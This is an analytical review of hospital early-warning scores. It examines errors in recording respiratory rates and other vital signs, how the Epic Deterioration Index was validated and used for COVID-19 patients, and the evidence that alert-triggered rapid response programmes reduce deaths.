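On NEWS2, a respiratory rate of 20 breaths a minute scores 0 and a rate of 21 scores 2. In *Error in respiratory rate measurement by direct observation*, Fogarty, West and colleagues examined 843,006 respiratory rates from 9,624 patients with suspected or confirmed COVID-19 in Nottingham's hospitals in 2020 and 2021. Staff recorded 20 on 125,149 occasions, against an expected 98,406, and 21 on 10,312, against an expected 32,395.

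The researchers think the likely cause is that nurses count breaths for 30 seconds and double the result, which always gives an even number. A patient who breathes 21 times a minute takes ten and a half breaths in that time, so the nurse counts 10 or 11 and records 20 or 22. About half of these patients lose 2 points they should have had, even though the nurse isn't trying to avoid a call. The patient in the opening example, with a rate of 22 and a total score of 7, would drop to 5 if the nurse missed a single breath.

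The expected counts depend on the curve that Fogarty and colleagues chose, a normal distribution with a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of 1.5. That curve is very narrow for patients with a lung infection. It implies that only about 100 of the 843,006 readings would be 24 or higher, whereas the real data had a long tail of fast rates, which the researchers left out when they fitted the curve. The table shows how the Nottingham counts change with two other normal curves. One uses the mean and standard deviation of the Adelaide readings, and the other comes from *The quality of vital signs measurements and value preferences* (Jackson, Woods and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 4,375,654 sets of vital signs from four Oxford hospitals.

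| Assumed curve | Expected at 20 | Excess at 20 | Expected at 21 | Shortfall at 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nottingham: mean 18, SD 1.5 | 98,406 | 26,743 | 32,395 | 22,083 |
| Oxford: mean 17, SD 2.1 | 57,700 | 67,400 | 26,100 | 15,800 |
| Adelaide: mean 18.9, SD 3.4 | 93,900 | 31,300 | 81,700 | 71,400 |

Respiratory rates of 21 are missing whichever curve is used for comparison, but the estimated number missing ranges from about 16,000 to 71,000. The Oxford and Adelaide curves can't settle the number, because they come from different kinds of patients than those in Nottingham.

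The larger weakness is that Fogarty and colleagues compared the counts with a curve that makes no allowance for the preference for even numbers. Doubling moves a true 21 to 20 or 22 about equally often, whereas a nurse avoiding the trigger would record both 21 and 22 as 20. The Adelaide model separates the two effects, and once it had allowed for the preference for even numbers, no excess remained at 20. In the Adelaide data, rates of 19, 20 and 21 were about as common as rates of 17, 16 and 15, so there was no dip beyond the limit. The Nottingham letter therefore shows a large measurement error at a threshold that matters, but it is weak evidence of bunching.

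### Counting, guessing and the normal value

Doubling 30-second counts may not explain the whole gap in Nottingham. On the researchers' own curve, about two-thirds of the expected readings of 21 were missing. Jackson and colleagues estimated that staff in Oxford doubled a 30-second count for only 22.5% of respiratory rates. Unless doubling is far more common in Nottingham, many of the readings of 20 must have another source.

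Recorded vital signs may stay below the trigger because staff guess them. Badawy, Nguyen and Clark (2017), in *Is everyone really breathing 20 times a minute?*, examined 36,966 admissions to six American hospitals and found that the highest respiratory rate of the day was 18 or 20 on 75% of hospital days. Even among patients with respiratory failure, the median highest rate was 20 on the day before transfer to intensive care. The researchers concluded that staff often look at the patient and write down a number that stands for "normal".

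Flenady, Dwyer and Applegarth collected written answers and interviews from 79 emergency nurses in Australia. Nurses admitted recording respiratory rates they had not counted. They thought counting was a waste of time for many patients, and one said she would never count for a patient with migraine while another had a diabetic emergency. But the score could not be completed without a value, so they entered one in the normal range. They described this as a way to finish the paperwork and save time for more urgent work, not as a way to avoid a trigger, and many felt uncomfortable about it.

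The MEWS scoring bands support the view that nurses write 18 or 20 breaths per minute out of habit rather than to keep the score low. MEWS gives 0 points for 9 to 14 breaths and 1 point for 15 to 20, so a nurse who wanted a low score would write 14. Writing 18 or 20 out of habit adds a point to the patient's score and, as Badawy and colleagues warn, can cause false alarms.

Temperature readings in Oxford also don't suggest that staff were trying to keep scores low. Staff recorded 36.0°C in 15.0% of sets, and Jackson and colleagues estimate that 11.3% of all temperatures were wrongly recorded as 36.0°C. Under NEWS2, 36.0 scores 1 point and 36.1 scores 0, so entering 36.0 in place of a normal temperature raises the total. The thermometer was separate from the machine that measured pulse and blood pressure, and the researchers suspect that staff sometimes entered a plausible value without taking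 the temperature. The excess was largest in the early morning round, and 36.0°C was much more common after a normal temperature (16.0%) than after an abnormal one (5.7%).

Staff who guess a vital sign can miss a sick patient even if they aren't trying to avoid the trigger. A patient with a temperature of 39.2°C should score 2, but a default entry of 36.0°C scores 1. Experience does little to prevent such errors. In *The accuracy of respiratory rate assessment by doctors*, about half of the doctors at a London teaching hospital said they estimated the rate at a glance. Only 48% recognised that the rates in three videos were all abnormal, and 18% failed to do so even when they assessed the rate formally.

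### Why a reading might land on the safe side

This leaves the bunching in Adelaide, for which Kleinig and colleagues offer several explanations without being able to choose between them.

- **Avoiding work.** An abnormal reading commits the nurse to further observations or a call, and perhaps to a colleague's irritation. If this were the main cause, bunching should increase on short-staffed shifts, which nobody has tested.
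- **Judgement.** A nurse who is sure that the patient is well may record the value that matches that impression. In that case the limit may be in the wrong place for many patients.
- **Choosing from a moving display.** A monitor may flicker between 94% and 96%, and the nurse can write down only one number. Choosing the normal one need not be a conscious decision.
- **Treatment to a target.** Staff often adjust oxygen until the saturation reaches a target such as 95%, so some of the excess there is real. This explanation works less well for a pulse of 99.

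The changing display probably explains much of the pattern, since it affects both pulse and saturation, and staff can choose a lower-scoring value from it without inventing one. The resulting error is also small, because a patient whose pulse is 101 is hardly sicker than one whose pulse is 99, but several such choices in one set of readings could lower an aggregate score by a few points.

Catalog of Bias' *End-digit preference bias* describes Syst-Eur, a trial of treatment for high systolic pressure that aimed for a reading below 150 mmHg. In the treated group, staff recorded an unusual number of readings of 148. The excess appeared in sitting readings, which the target applied to, but not in standing or lying readings. Treatment lowers pressure in every position, so the drug alone is unlikely to have caused the excess. Researchers could use a similar comparison on wards to separate real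 changes from recording habits, by checking whether readings that no protocol acts on also cluster.

The best evidence on motive comes from asking staff. Many nurses surveyed by Le Lagadec and colleagues admitted to recording readings inaccurately when they disagreed with the score. Some false readings are therefore deliberate, but the survey does not show how often each nurse records them.

Nurses may also change what they record when managers monitor them. *Impact of using data from electronic protocols in nursing performance management* reports interviews with 17 nursing staff at an English hospital that had begun to compare wards on how punctually they took observations. The handheld device showed a red clock when a set was overdue and gave no way to record a legitimate reason for the delay, such as a crash on the ward. One nurse said that some colleagues selected a particular setting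 to stop the clock when they knew the patient was stable. This hid a missed set of readings rather than altering one, but the incentive was similar, and it too made the ward's compliance look better in the database than it was.

### Errors in adding up the score

Staff can record accurate readings and still get the total wrong. On one surgical ward in Oxford, researchers rechecked 16,795 sets of observations that staff had scored on paper for 200 patients. Of the 1,554 sets that should have triggered an alert, 515 (33.1%) had no alerting score on the chart. Errors were most common when a patient first became unstable. After three or more totals of 0 in a row, staff mis-scored 55.3% of the sets that broke the run, compared with 3.0% of sets within it, apparently because they expected another 0.

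But the mistakes were not random. When staff wrongly recorded a score below the threshold, the next set of vital signs scored below it 73.2% of the time, compared with 45.8% after a correctly scored alert. When they wrongly recorded an alert, the next set was a true alert 14.7% of the time, compared with 4.2% after a correct score below the threshold. The researchers concluded that staff had sensed improvement or decline before it showed in the score, and proposed counting clinicians' concern toward the total.

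At least part of this has a simpler explanation. Most scoring errors are probably small, so they are most likely to change the alert when the true total is close to the threshold. Patients near the threshold will also often cross it in either direction by the next round, whatever the nurse has noticed. The researchers did not compare observation sets with the same true score, which would have tested this.

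Software removes the arithmetic errors. *AutoPEWS* compared hand-calculated and automatic versions of a children's early-warning score in 23,514 sets of observations. For the breathing component, the automatic score matched the recorded respiratory rate 99.97% of the time, compared with 86% for the manual score. The automatic totals averaged 0.65 and the manual totals 0.34, so the manual scores tended to understate the danger. Some of the difference may reflect nurses' judgement, because the two versions agreed least on behaviour and circulation. But the software still relies on the respiratory rate the nurse enters, even if that rate is a guess.

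### Would automatic measurement solve the problem?

Fogarty and colleagues recommend using a device to measure breathing, since machines have long measured the pulse. Gonem, Stones and colleagues (2025) tested such a device on 31 patients on three respiratory wards in Nottingham, in *Comparison of manual and automated respiratory rate measurements on hospital wards*. The patients wore a sensor on the lower chest, and the researchers paired 1,121 of its readings with nurses' counts taken within 15 minutes.

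Nurses recorded a respiratory rate of 20 in 22.7% of cases and 21 in 3.4%, with another peak at 24. The sensor's readings formed a smooth curve that peaked at 24. Nurses who count breaths for 15 seconds and multiply by four would get both 20 and 24. But these are also the last values before the NEWS2 score rises, since 21 scores 2 and 25 scores 3, so even this comparison cannot show whether nurses were using a counting shortcut or recording values to stay below the next threshold.

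The sensor did not establish the true breathing rates. Its readings averaged 2.5 breaths a minute higher than the nurses', with differences ranging from about 8 lower to 13 higher. When at least one method showed a change of more than 2 breaths a minute from one pair of readings to the next, the two agreed on the direction only 56% of the time. Movement may have distorted the sensor's readings, and it may also have picked up patients' activity just before or after a nurse counted them at rest. Gonem and colleagues concluded that the device needs more development before widespread use. This conclusion is somewhat more credible because the team included staff of the device's manufacturer.

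Studies differ on whether respiratory rates recorded automatically or by nurses better predict harm. In one, automatic rates predicted death in hospital and nurses' rates did not. In another, by Churpek and colleagues, nurses' rates better predicted admission to intensive care, perhaps because nurses adjusted the number to reflect their concern. Staff may also arrange a transfer sooner when they see a high rate on the chart, which would make the nurses' figures look more predictive. If nurses do put their worry into the respiratory rate, a hospital that installs sensors will lose that signal unless nurses can record it elsewhere.

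Automation could also make the deterioration indices less accurate. Kleinig and colleagues warn that a model trained on readings people entered may perform worse on sensor readings, which have no excess of even or normal values.

A cheaper remedy is to make counting easier. In *Improving respiratory rate accuracy* (2019), an American ward fitted timers to its vital-sign carts and trained assistants to count breaths while the blood pressure cuff inflated and deflated. The share of recorded rates within 2 breaths of a reference count rose from 36% to 58%. A full set of vital signs also took less time, which answers the emergency nurses' complaint about wasted time. But 42% of the rates were still off by more than 2 breaths, and at a rate of 20 an error of one can change the score.

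## How was the Epic Deterioration Index used in COVID-19?

In spring 2020, American hospitals used the EDI to help decide which COVID-19 patients to watch more closely and which to move to a hospital with intensive care. At least one also considered using it to choose patients for a field hospital. Nobody had yet published an independent test of the index on any patients. Clinicians said that the score informed their decisions, but the published accounts do not report how many decisions it changed. In the first independent test, at the University of Michigan, the index ranked patients by risk fairly well, but at a threshold high enough for most alarms to be right, it caught only 39% of those who deteriorated.

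### An older model for a new disease

Epic trained and tested the EDI on more than 100,000 hospital stays between 2012 and 2016, so none of the patients had COVID-19. An Epic spokesperson told the medical news site STAT that by 1 April 2020 nearly 50 health systems were using it for patients with all kinds of illness (report reproduced on the blog Awesome Capital as *Stanford launches an accelerated test of AI*, 2020). Epic had recently sent hospitals an update for measuring how well the index worked in COVID-19 patients. The spokesperson said the model performed well and needed no changes.

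Stanford chose the EDI because its record system already included the index. Ron Li, the physician who led the work, had been testing it on the hospital's general patients and switched to those with COVID-19. Stanford had admitted only dozens of COVID-19 patients, perhaps too few for a full test. The hospital planned to act on the score only if the test went well.

Other hospitals were already using the model. On 22 April, Epic's *Artificial Intelligence Triggers Fast, Lifesaving Care for COVID-19 Patients* (2020) announced that hundreds of hospitals were using it and quoted a doctor at Confluence Health in Washington state, who said it was "helping save lives". Two days later, a STAT article reposted by Awesome Capital, *Hospitals use AI to predict Covid-19 patient decline, before knowing it works* (2020), reported that dozens of hospitals were applying the model to COVID-19 patients while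 many of them struggled to test it. KFF Health News' digest *‘Err On The Side Of Patient Care’* called this reliance premature.

*Validating a Widely Implemented Deterioration Index Model Among Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients* (Singh, Valley and colleagues, 2020), the first independent test of the index, appeared as a preprint on 29 April, before peer review. On 18 May Epic (2020) said that 21 organisations were using the index for more than 16,000 COVID-19 patients and that a study from six health systems had shown it to be effective. The announcement did not give the index's sensitivity or false-alarm rate in that study. The Michigan team behind the April preprint posted a larger version of its study in June, and a journal published the final version in March 2021.

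### Whom to watch, whom to move, whom to send elsewhere

Doctors at Parkview Health, which runs nine hospitals in Indiana and Ohio, looked at nearly 100 cases and found that 75% of the patients who had scored between 38 and 55 on the index later went to intensive care. Clinicians then used that range to help decide which patients needed closer monitoring and whether to move patients from outlying hospitals to larger ones with intensive care units.

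The 75% is hard to interpret. Patients whose scores climb to 80 often pass through the 40s first, so the group probably included many people whom a higher threshold would also have caught. Neither Epic nor STAT reported how patients above or below the range fared. Epic added that in more than 40% of cases where a patient needed a ventilator, the model had shown a high risk more than three hours ahead. In the other cases, possibly nearly 60%, the warning came later or not at all.

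STAT reported that clinicians at Michigan watched patients' scores on ward rounds and in a command centre, using thresholds from the hospital's own early analysis. Karandeep Singh, who took part in that analysis, said the score was hard to follow from hour to hour because it could swing from 70 to 30 to 40. Some patients stayed in the middle range for days and then suddenly needed intensive care, while others with similar scores never did.

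Stanford decided not to let any score automatically trigger a transfer to intensive care or the use of a breathing tube. Li's team wanted to find the scores, or changes in scores, that should prompt a nurse to check a patient more often or a clinician to take a closer look. Similarly, Stanford's later protocol for ward patients requires a conversation after an alert but no particular treatment.

The riskiest use of the EDI was to choose patients for lower-acuity beds, because a patient wrongly scored as safe would be further from help. In March 2020, Michigan Medicine's best-case forecast was three times as many patients as its 1,000 beds could hold, and it prepared a field hospital in an indoor running track. Reuter's *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models* describes how the hospital turned to the EDI two weeks before the site was due to open. The researchers found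 a score below which 90% of patients did not go on to need intensive care. Singh told Reuter that they did not think this was enough to base decisions on, though they would have considered it if patients had far outnumbered beds, which never happened.

To show that a score changed a decision, researchers need to know what clinicians would have done without it. They could ask for the clinician's plan before revealing the score, or compare periods with and without it. The reports on the EDI in COVID-19 describe neither. *Multisite implementation of a workflow-integrated machine learning system* compared periods before and after emergency department staff could see a different tool, which gave a patient's risk of deteriorating from COVID-19. Admission rates were similar in the 22,347 visits before and the 11,348 visits after. Among patients the tool rated as high-risk, deaths fell from 6.7%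 to 2.9%, but treatment for COVID-19 may also have improved between the two periods.

Reuter contacted 80 hospitals for the trade publication MedCity News in early 2021, and 12 of the 26 that replied had used machine learning or automated decision tools in their pandemic response. Duke Health, UC San Francisco Health and Dignity Health chose not to use them. Duke's chief officer for data quality said that a model that suited last month's conditions might not suit next month's.

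### The Michigan test

The published version, *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model* (Singh, Valley and colleagues, 2021), covers 392 COVID-19 admissions to Michigan Medicine between 9 March and 20 May 2020, excluding patients who went straight to intensive care. In 103 of these admissions (26%), the patient later needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died in hospital. Because the software recalculated the score every 15 minutes, the researchers checked whether each patient's score had ever crossed a given threshold before the event. By this measure, the AUROC was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.84).

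Two intensive care specialists on the team chose a high threshold of 68.8 as the score at which a patient would probably need intensive care. The counts in the table were calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| | Deteriorated | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDI reached 68.8 | 40 | 14 | 54 |
| EDI never reached 68.8 | 63 | 275 | 338 |
| Total | 103 | 289 | 392 |

Nearly three in four alarms were correct, but the index missed 63 of the 103 patients who deteriorated. The median warning time was 24 hours, long enough to find a bed, but for a quarter of the patients it was 1.4 hours or less.

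The low threshold, 37.9, was meant to identify patients who could be moved to a field hospital. The researchers looked at the 286 patients who were still in hospital after 48 hours and had not yet deteriorated, 55 of whom later did. The index's AUROC for this group was only 0.65. Of the patients who had never scored above 37.9, 90% stayed well, so one in ten of those marked low-risk would have deteriorated in the field hospital.

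It is unclear how many beds this would have freed. The paper gives the size of the low-risk group as 14 patients, or 13%, but 14 is 5% of 286. The figure appears to be left over from the first preprint, in which 14 patients made up 13% of a group of 109. The other results imply a larger group. A sensitivity of 91% means that five of the 55 later deteriorations were among the low-risk patients, and if those five were a tenth of the group, the group had about 50 patients.

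Scores did not differ by race or sex, and the index was about equally accurate for men and women and across the racial groups compared. Black patients made up 43% of the cohort, making this a more informative test than most, but Singh and colleagues say the confidence intervals were too wide to rule out bias against them. Similar scores are also an imperfect measure of fairness because White patients deteriorated more often than others in this cohort without scoring higher, so the same score may have meant different risks in different groups.

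The published paper describes the clinicians as blinded to the score, because no clinical protocol used it. This seems to conflict with STAT's report in April that clinicians were watching the score on rounds, and with Reuters' account that rapid response teams used it when checking on patients. Both could be true if clinicians used it informally or started using it late. But if a high score led some doctors to move patients to intensive care, the index would look more accurate than it was.

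The team also tested Li's suggestion that a rapid rise matters more than a high score. He had told STAT that a steady 70 was less worrying than a jump from 20 to 80 within ten hours. In the first preprint, how steeply the score had risen over four hours predicted deterioration less well than the score itself (AUROC 0.68 versus 0.76). The swings that Singh described probably explain this. The index uses only the latest value of each measurement, so a single odd pulse reading can make a patient seem to be declining suddenly.

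### Why good ranking did not mean few misses

The index had an AUROC of 0.79, meaning it scored a patient who deteriorated higher than one who did not about four times in five. But a ward doctor has to decide whether a particular patient's score is high enough to act on, which depends on how much the scores of the two groups overlap.

A simplified model gives an idea of the overlap. Suppose the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width. Then:

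Sensitivity = Φ(d − z)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, d is the distance between the two averages, and z is how far the threshold lies above the average of the patients who stay well, with d and z both in standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.79 corresponds to a d of 1.14. A threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the patients who stay well has a z of 1.64 and catches about 31% of those who deteriorate. The Michigan threshold also wrongly flagged about 5%, but it caught 39% of those who deteriorated, a little more than the model predicts.

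Under the same assumptions, catching 80% of the patients who deteriorated would require a threshold low enough to flag 38% of those who stayed well. In the Michigan cohort, that would mean about 82 correct alarms and 111 false ones. The specialists accepted low sensitivity in choosing a threshold at which staff could trust an alarm. Singh and colleagues found no single threshold with both a high positive predictive value and a high sensitivity. They concluded that the index had limited value for the large majority of patients, whose scores fell in the middle range. Parkview's range of 38 to 55 lies entirely within that middle range.

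Even the 74% of flagged patients who deteriorated depended on how sick the patients in the study were. In the Michigan study, 26% of patients deteriorated, compared with 4.6% of ward admissions at Yale. With the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 28% of flagged patients at Yale would have deteriorated. Patel and colleagues rated the Michigan study at high risk of selection bias because it included only COVID-19 patients. That is a good reason not to apply its figures to other wards, but it does not make them a less accurate description of the first wave.

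### Models built for COVID-19

Several of the Michigan researchers later built their own model and published it in full in *Early identification of patients admitted to hospital for covid-19* (Kamran, Tang and colleagues, 2022). They trained it on 35,040 earlier admissions of patients with respiratory distress, because there were too few COVID-19 patients at the start, and cut the 2,686 variables in the record down to nine. Six are age, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, oxygen flow and two blood gas results. The other three describe the patient's care: whether staff measured oxygen continuously or intermittently, how far they raised the head of the bed, and whether the patient was standing, sitting or lying for the blood pressure reading. As with CONCERN, part of the signal probably comes from what staff already thought about the patient's condition.

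Every four hours the software converts these variables into 88 yes-or-no features and averages the predictions of 500 logistic regressions. The model predicts whether the patient will, within five days of admission, die or need a ventilator, heated high-flow oxygen or drugs to support blood pressure. The researchers sent their code to 12 other American medical centres, which ran it on their own records, so no patient data had to leave a hospital. Across 8,335 admissions the AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.84. At two centres it fell below 0.6 in summer 2020, when they had few patients, and the drop could have been due to chance. All the centres used Epic's record system, so the model remains untested on other systems.

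Kaiser Permanente Southern California built a COVID-19 index on top of the EDI. *Development and Validation of the COVID-19 Hospitalized Patient Deterioration Index* (2023) describes a model that combines the patient's highest recent EDI with oxygen saturation, oxygen flow, the change in that flow, platelet count and any order against resuscitation or intubation from the previous year. Like NEWS2, the EDI records only whether a patient is on oxygen, not how much. The amount is one of the most useful signs in a disease whose main danger is lung failure, and the researchers found that including it improved prediction.

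The table compares the EDI's results in COVID-19 patients with those of each team's own model. It includes an earlier Michigan study, *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, which tested the PICTURE model.

| Source | COVID-19 hospital stays | AUROC of the EDI | AUROC of the team's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 392 | 0.79 | – |
| *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers* | 607 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
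| Kamran and colleagues | 956 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Kaiser Permanente Southern California | 4,545 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

In every comparison, the team that ran the test had built the better-performing model, and the EDI was used for a task it was not designed for. Epic designed it to predict events up to 38 hours ahead, while the Kaiser researchers looked 72 hours ahead and Kamran and colleagues up to five days. In the latter study, 83.5% of the first events at Michigan were a move to high-flow oxygen, which the EDI was not designed to predict. All of those patients were already on oxygen, so the EDI's oxygen input could not distinguish between them. Even so, two teams in different states found that a few respiratory measurements improved predictions considerably.

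Both new models could identify low-risk patients better than the EDI had. Kamran and colleagues set a threshold at which at least 95% of the patients marked as low-risk stayed well. In the cohort where their model did best, it identified 41.6% of the low-risk patients after 48 hours in hospital. Discharging them early could have saved 5.2 bed days per patient, assuming nothing else, such as having nobody at home to help, kept them in hospital. The Kaiser index placed 74% of patients in one of its two lowest risk groups at some point in their stay, and 1.2% and 4.3% of the patients in those groups deteriorated within 72 hours. It marked 12% of patients as high-risk, and about half of them deteriorated.

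Neither team showed that its model changed what doctors did. Kamran and colleagues had not put theirs into practice. Kaiser had built its index into the record system for clinicians to consult, but the paper does not report whether it led to patients going home sooner, and nobody had tested the index outside Kaiser. The paper came out in December 2023, more than three years after the first wave.

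### What the emergency justified

Hospitals had good reason to look at a score that their software was already calculating, because doctors had little experience of the disease and a full test of the score would have taken months. If a high score only leads a nurse to check on a patient once more, a false alarm takes a few minutes, although on an overstretched ward that time is taken from another patient, perhaps one of the 61% whom the threshold missed. Stanford did not let any score move a patient by itself, and Michigan was reluctant to fill a field hospital on the strength of a 90% figure. Both matched their use of the score to the harm that an error could do. Michigan also made results public about seven weeks after its first study patient arrived.

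Epic claimed in an announcement that the index was "helping save lives" before anyone had compared the outcomes of patients treated with and without it. Singh told STAT that same week that such a comparison would need a trial and that the question was "unanswerable right now". Epic had data from six health systems by May, and publishing them would have helped hospitals that were choosing a threshold.

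Parkview's use of the middle range falls in between. Its chief medical informatics officer, Mark Pierce, acknowledged that nobody had enough cases for a statistically valid test. Moving a patient too early is also usually safer than moving one too late. But a hospital acting on fewer than 100 cases could have recorded, for each transfer, whether the doctor would have ordered it without the score. A few hundred such records would have shown how often the score changed the decision. The press reports don't include this information. Most of the hospitals in Reuter's survey did not tell patients that a model had played a part in their care.

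Testing the Epic Deterioration Index on ordinary patients before the pandemic would not have settled how well it worked for patients with COVID-19. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that daily alerts from another Epic product, a model that predicts sepsis, rose by 43% when the pandemic began, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The number of alerts per patient therefore more than doubled. Some of the increase may have been correct, since the remaining patients were sicker, but the alert still behaved differently from what staff were used to.

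The 2020 results come from the first months of a new disease, before vaccines and most treatments. Singh and colleagues called for Epic to publish the model's parameters, for other hospitals to test the thresholds, and for someone to link the scores to a specific response and see whether patients do better. Other hospitals have since tested the index on general patients, and at Yale it was less accurate than NEWS. In Minnesota, Byrd and colleagues found that it discriminated poorly when measured by hospital stay, the same method that had given a score of 0.79 at Michigan. Stanford tied the index to a protocol and published the effect on patients in 2024. The parameters were still not public when Edelson and colleagues reviewed the evidence that year.

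## Do patients do better when a score triggers the response?

Two American hospital systems report fewer deaths after connecting software alerts to their rapid response teams. At Kaiser Permanente, patients were 16% less likely to die within 30 days of an alert at hospitals where the programme was running. In New Jersey, the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Both programmes also included training and new routines, so it is unclear how much the score itself contributed. Two studies that compared individual patients rather than whole hospitals found no clear fall in deaths, but they were much smaller.

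### Response teams before the software

A score can save lives only if the staff who respond to it can. Australian researchers tested whether such responders help in the MERIT trial (2005), which randomly assigned 23 hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team or continue as before. According to *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams*, a later analysis of the trial's data, the researchers recorded outcomes for two months, spent four months preparing staff, and then ran the teams for six. The main outcome combined cardiac arrests, unplanned admissions to intensive care and unexpected deaths on general wards, excluding arrests and deaths in patients with a decision against resuscitation.

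In the MERIT trial, hospitals with a team did not have significantly fewer of these events, but the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit because results varied widely between hospitals and it included only 23. Staff also called the teams only 8.7 times per 1,000 admissions. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* reports lower long-term mortality at one hospital with a team, where there were 48.7 calls per 1,000 patients after a year of preparation. The two rates are not quite comparable, since the surgical study included only patients who had major operations and MERIT counted every admission.

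MERIT's combined outcome may also have biased the result against the teams. A team that reaches a patient in time may transfer them to intensive care, and the outcome counted that transfer as an event, as it did a death.

A Cochrane Collaboration review found nearly 5,000 potentially relevant studies of outreach teams, but only two were randomised trials that met its criteria, according to *The impact of changes in intensive care organization on patient outcome*. One was MERIT. In the other, Priestley and colleagues found that a nurse-led outreach service reduced deaths in hospital. Cochrane judged the evidence inconclusive.

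Later reviews included more studies, but few had strong designs. Only five of the 29 studies in *Rapid response systems* were randomised, had a control group or tracked the trend over time. A common alternative is to compare a hospital with its own past. Beitler, Link and colleagues (2011) did this at a public teaching hospital in *Reduction in hospital-wide mortality after implementation of a rapid response team*, and reported fewer deaths after the team was introduced. Staff could call the team based on clinical judgement as well as vital signs.

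However, hospital death rates often fall without a new team. *Assessing the Impact of a Rapid Response Team on Code Blue Incidents* describes an Indian hospital where deaths fell after a team began work, but the fall was no longer evident once the researchers adjusted for the long-term trend. Comparison with neighbouring hospitals can help estimate that trend. In Montpellier, unexpected deaths fell from 21.9 to 17.4 per 1,000 admissions at the one hospital that set up a team and did not change significantly at three others, according to an abstract in *French Intensive Care Society, International congress* (2016). This comparison cannot separate the team's effect from that of anything else that changed at that hospital.

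A recent overview of reviews, *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, concludes that response systems based on early-warning scores produce, at best, small and inconsistent reductions in unexpected deaths, cardiac arrests and intensive care admissions.

### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in Northern California use their own model, Advance Alert Monitor. Every hour it estimates the chance that a patient will die on the ward or go to intensive care unexpectedly in the next 12 hours, and it raises an alert when that chance reaches 8%. Escobar (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, reports one new alert a day for every 35 patients. The model's sensitivity at the 8% threshold is 49%.

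To avoid alert fatigue, Kaiser showed the alerts only to its remote nurses, who called the hospital's response nurse if needed. Each hospital had a response nurse on duty day and night who had no patients of their own. The patient's doctor could begin a rescue plan, request an urgent palliative care consultation, or both. The remote nurse then monitored the patient and checked that the hospital followed the programme's standards.

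After a pilot at two hospitals, Kaiser introduced the programme at the other 19 in turn, from August 2016 to January 2019. The order was random for the first three, then depended on geography and the availability of the implementation teams. At hospitals still waiting for the programme, the researchers retrospectively identified 28,462 stays in which the patient would have triggered an alert. They compared these with 15,487 stays in which an alert led to a response.

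Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of patients died where the programme was running and 20.4% where it was not. The table gives the risks relative to usual care, adjusted for illness, age and the background trend. For patients who never reached the threshold, the researchers counted the 30 days from admission.

| Outcome within 30 days | Patients who reached the threshold | Patients who never did |
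|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.84 (95% CI 0.78–0.90) | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
| Admission to intensive care | 0.91 (0.84–0.98) | 0.94 (0.89–0.99) |

The risk of death hardly changed among patients without alerts (right-hand column), which suggests that the fall in deaths among patients with alerts wasn't due to care improving for everybody. But intensive care admissions fell almost as much among patients without alerts as among those with them, so something other than the alerts was probably reducing admissions.

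The unadjusted death rate was lower after activation at all 19 hospitals, so one or two exceptional sites are unlikely to have produced the result. The later hospitals add little evidence, though, since seven hospitals supplied 80% of the stays with a response, and the last to join supplied 71 stays.

Escobar estimates that the programme avoided 520 deaths a year. That figure must be for a system with every hospital taking part, because applying the adjusted difference of 3.8 percentage points to the 15,487 stays in which staff acted on an alert gives about 590 avoided deaths over the whole study.

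It is unclear how the programme worked. The researchers found no clinically significant differences in how often staff measured vital signs, which treatments they gave, or how often patients' care directives changed. Patients were less likely to die without a palliative care referral, but that doesn't explain why fewer died. The relevant changes may not have been recorded. For instance, patients may have received the same antibiotics a few hours sooner, but the researchers could not identify exactly when clinicians acted after an alert. They accept that they cannot rule out "broad institutional cultural change" as the cause. Such a change would not necessarily affect outcomes in low-risk patients, because staff who had become more alert to deterioration would mostly help those who were deteriorating.

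### Stanford's comparison at the threshold

At Stanford, Gallo and colleagues compared patients on the same wards during the same period. The hospital introduced its EDI alert, with the huddle between nurse and doctors, on four general medical units in 2021. The analysis covered the 9,938 adults admitted to those units after the alert started on each one, up to November 2022.

They used a method called regression discontinuity. A patient whose highest EDI score was 64 is about as ill as one whose highest was 66, and chance variation in a reading can put either of them on the other side of the line. Only the patient at 66 triggers a huddle. The researchers fitted one line to the outcomes of patients below the threshold of 65 and another to those above it, then measured the gap where the lines met the threshold:

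Effect of the alert = rate at 65 predicted from patients above − rate at 65 predicted from patients below

The main analysis used only the 963 patients who scored within 7 points of 65, about a tenth of the total.

| Outcome | Estimated change at the threshold, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team call, intensive care transfer or cardiac arrest | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
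| Any of these, or death in hospital | −7.0 | −16.6 to 2.6 |
| Transfer to intensive care | −7.5 | −16.7 to 1.6 |
| Team call or cardiac arrest | −4.1 | −11.3 to 3.1 |
| Death in hospital | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |

The first row is the main result, which the researchers chose in advance. Its confidence interval runs from almost no effect to an effect on a fifth of the patients, and it was no longer statistically significant when they included patients whose scores were more than 9 points from the threshold. None of its components was significant on its own.

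Three checks supported the design. Patients with scores on either side of the 65 threshold were similar in age and existing illness. Scores did not bunch just below the threshold, as they might have if staff had been adjusting readings to avoid an alert. The same analysis showed no significant gap among patients whose scores nobody saw, from before the launch and from other units.

The outcome is harder to interpret because a rapid response call is a form of help as well as a sign of trouble. If the huddle led doctors to treat an infection early and the patient no longer needed the team, the fall in calls was a success. But staff who had just discussed a patient might also have felt that they had the situation under control and not called when they should have. Fewer calls counted towards success at Stanford, whereas a low number of calls was a possible reason for failure in MERIT.

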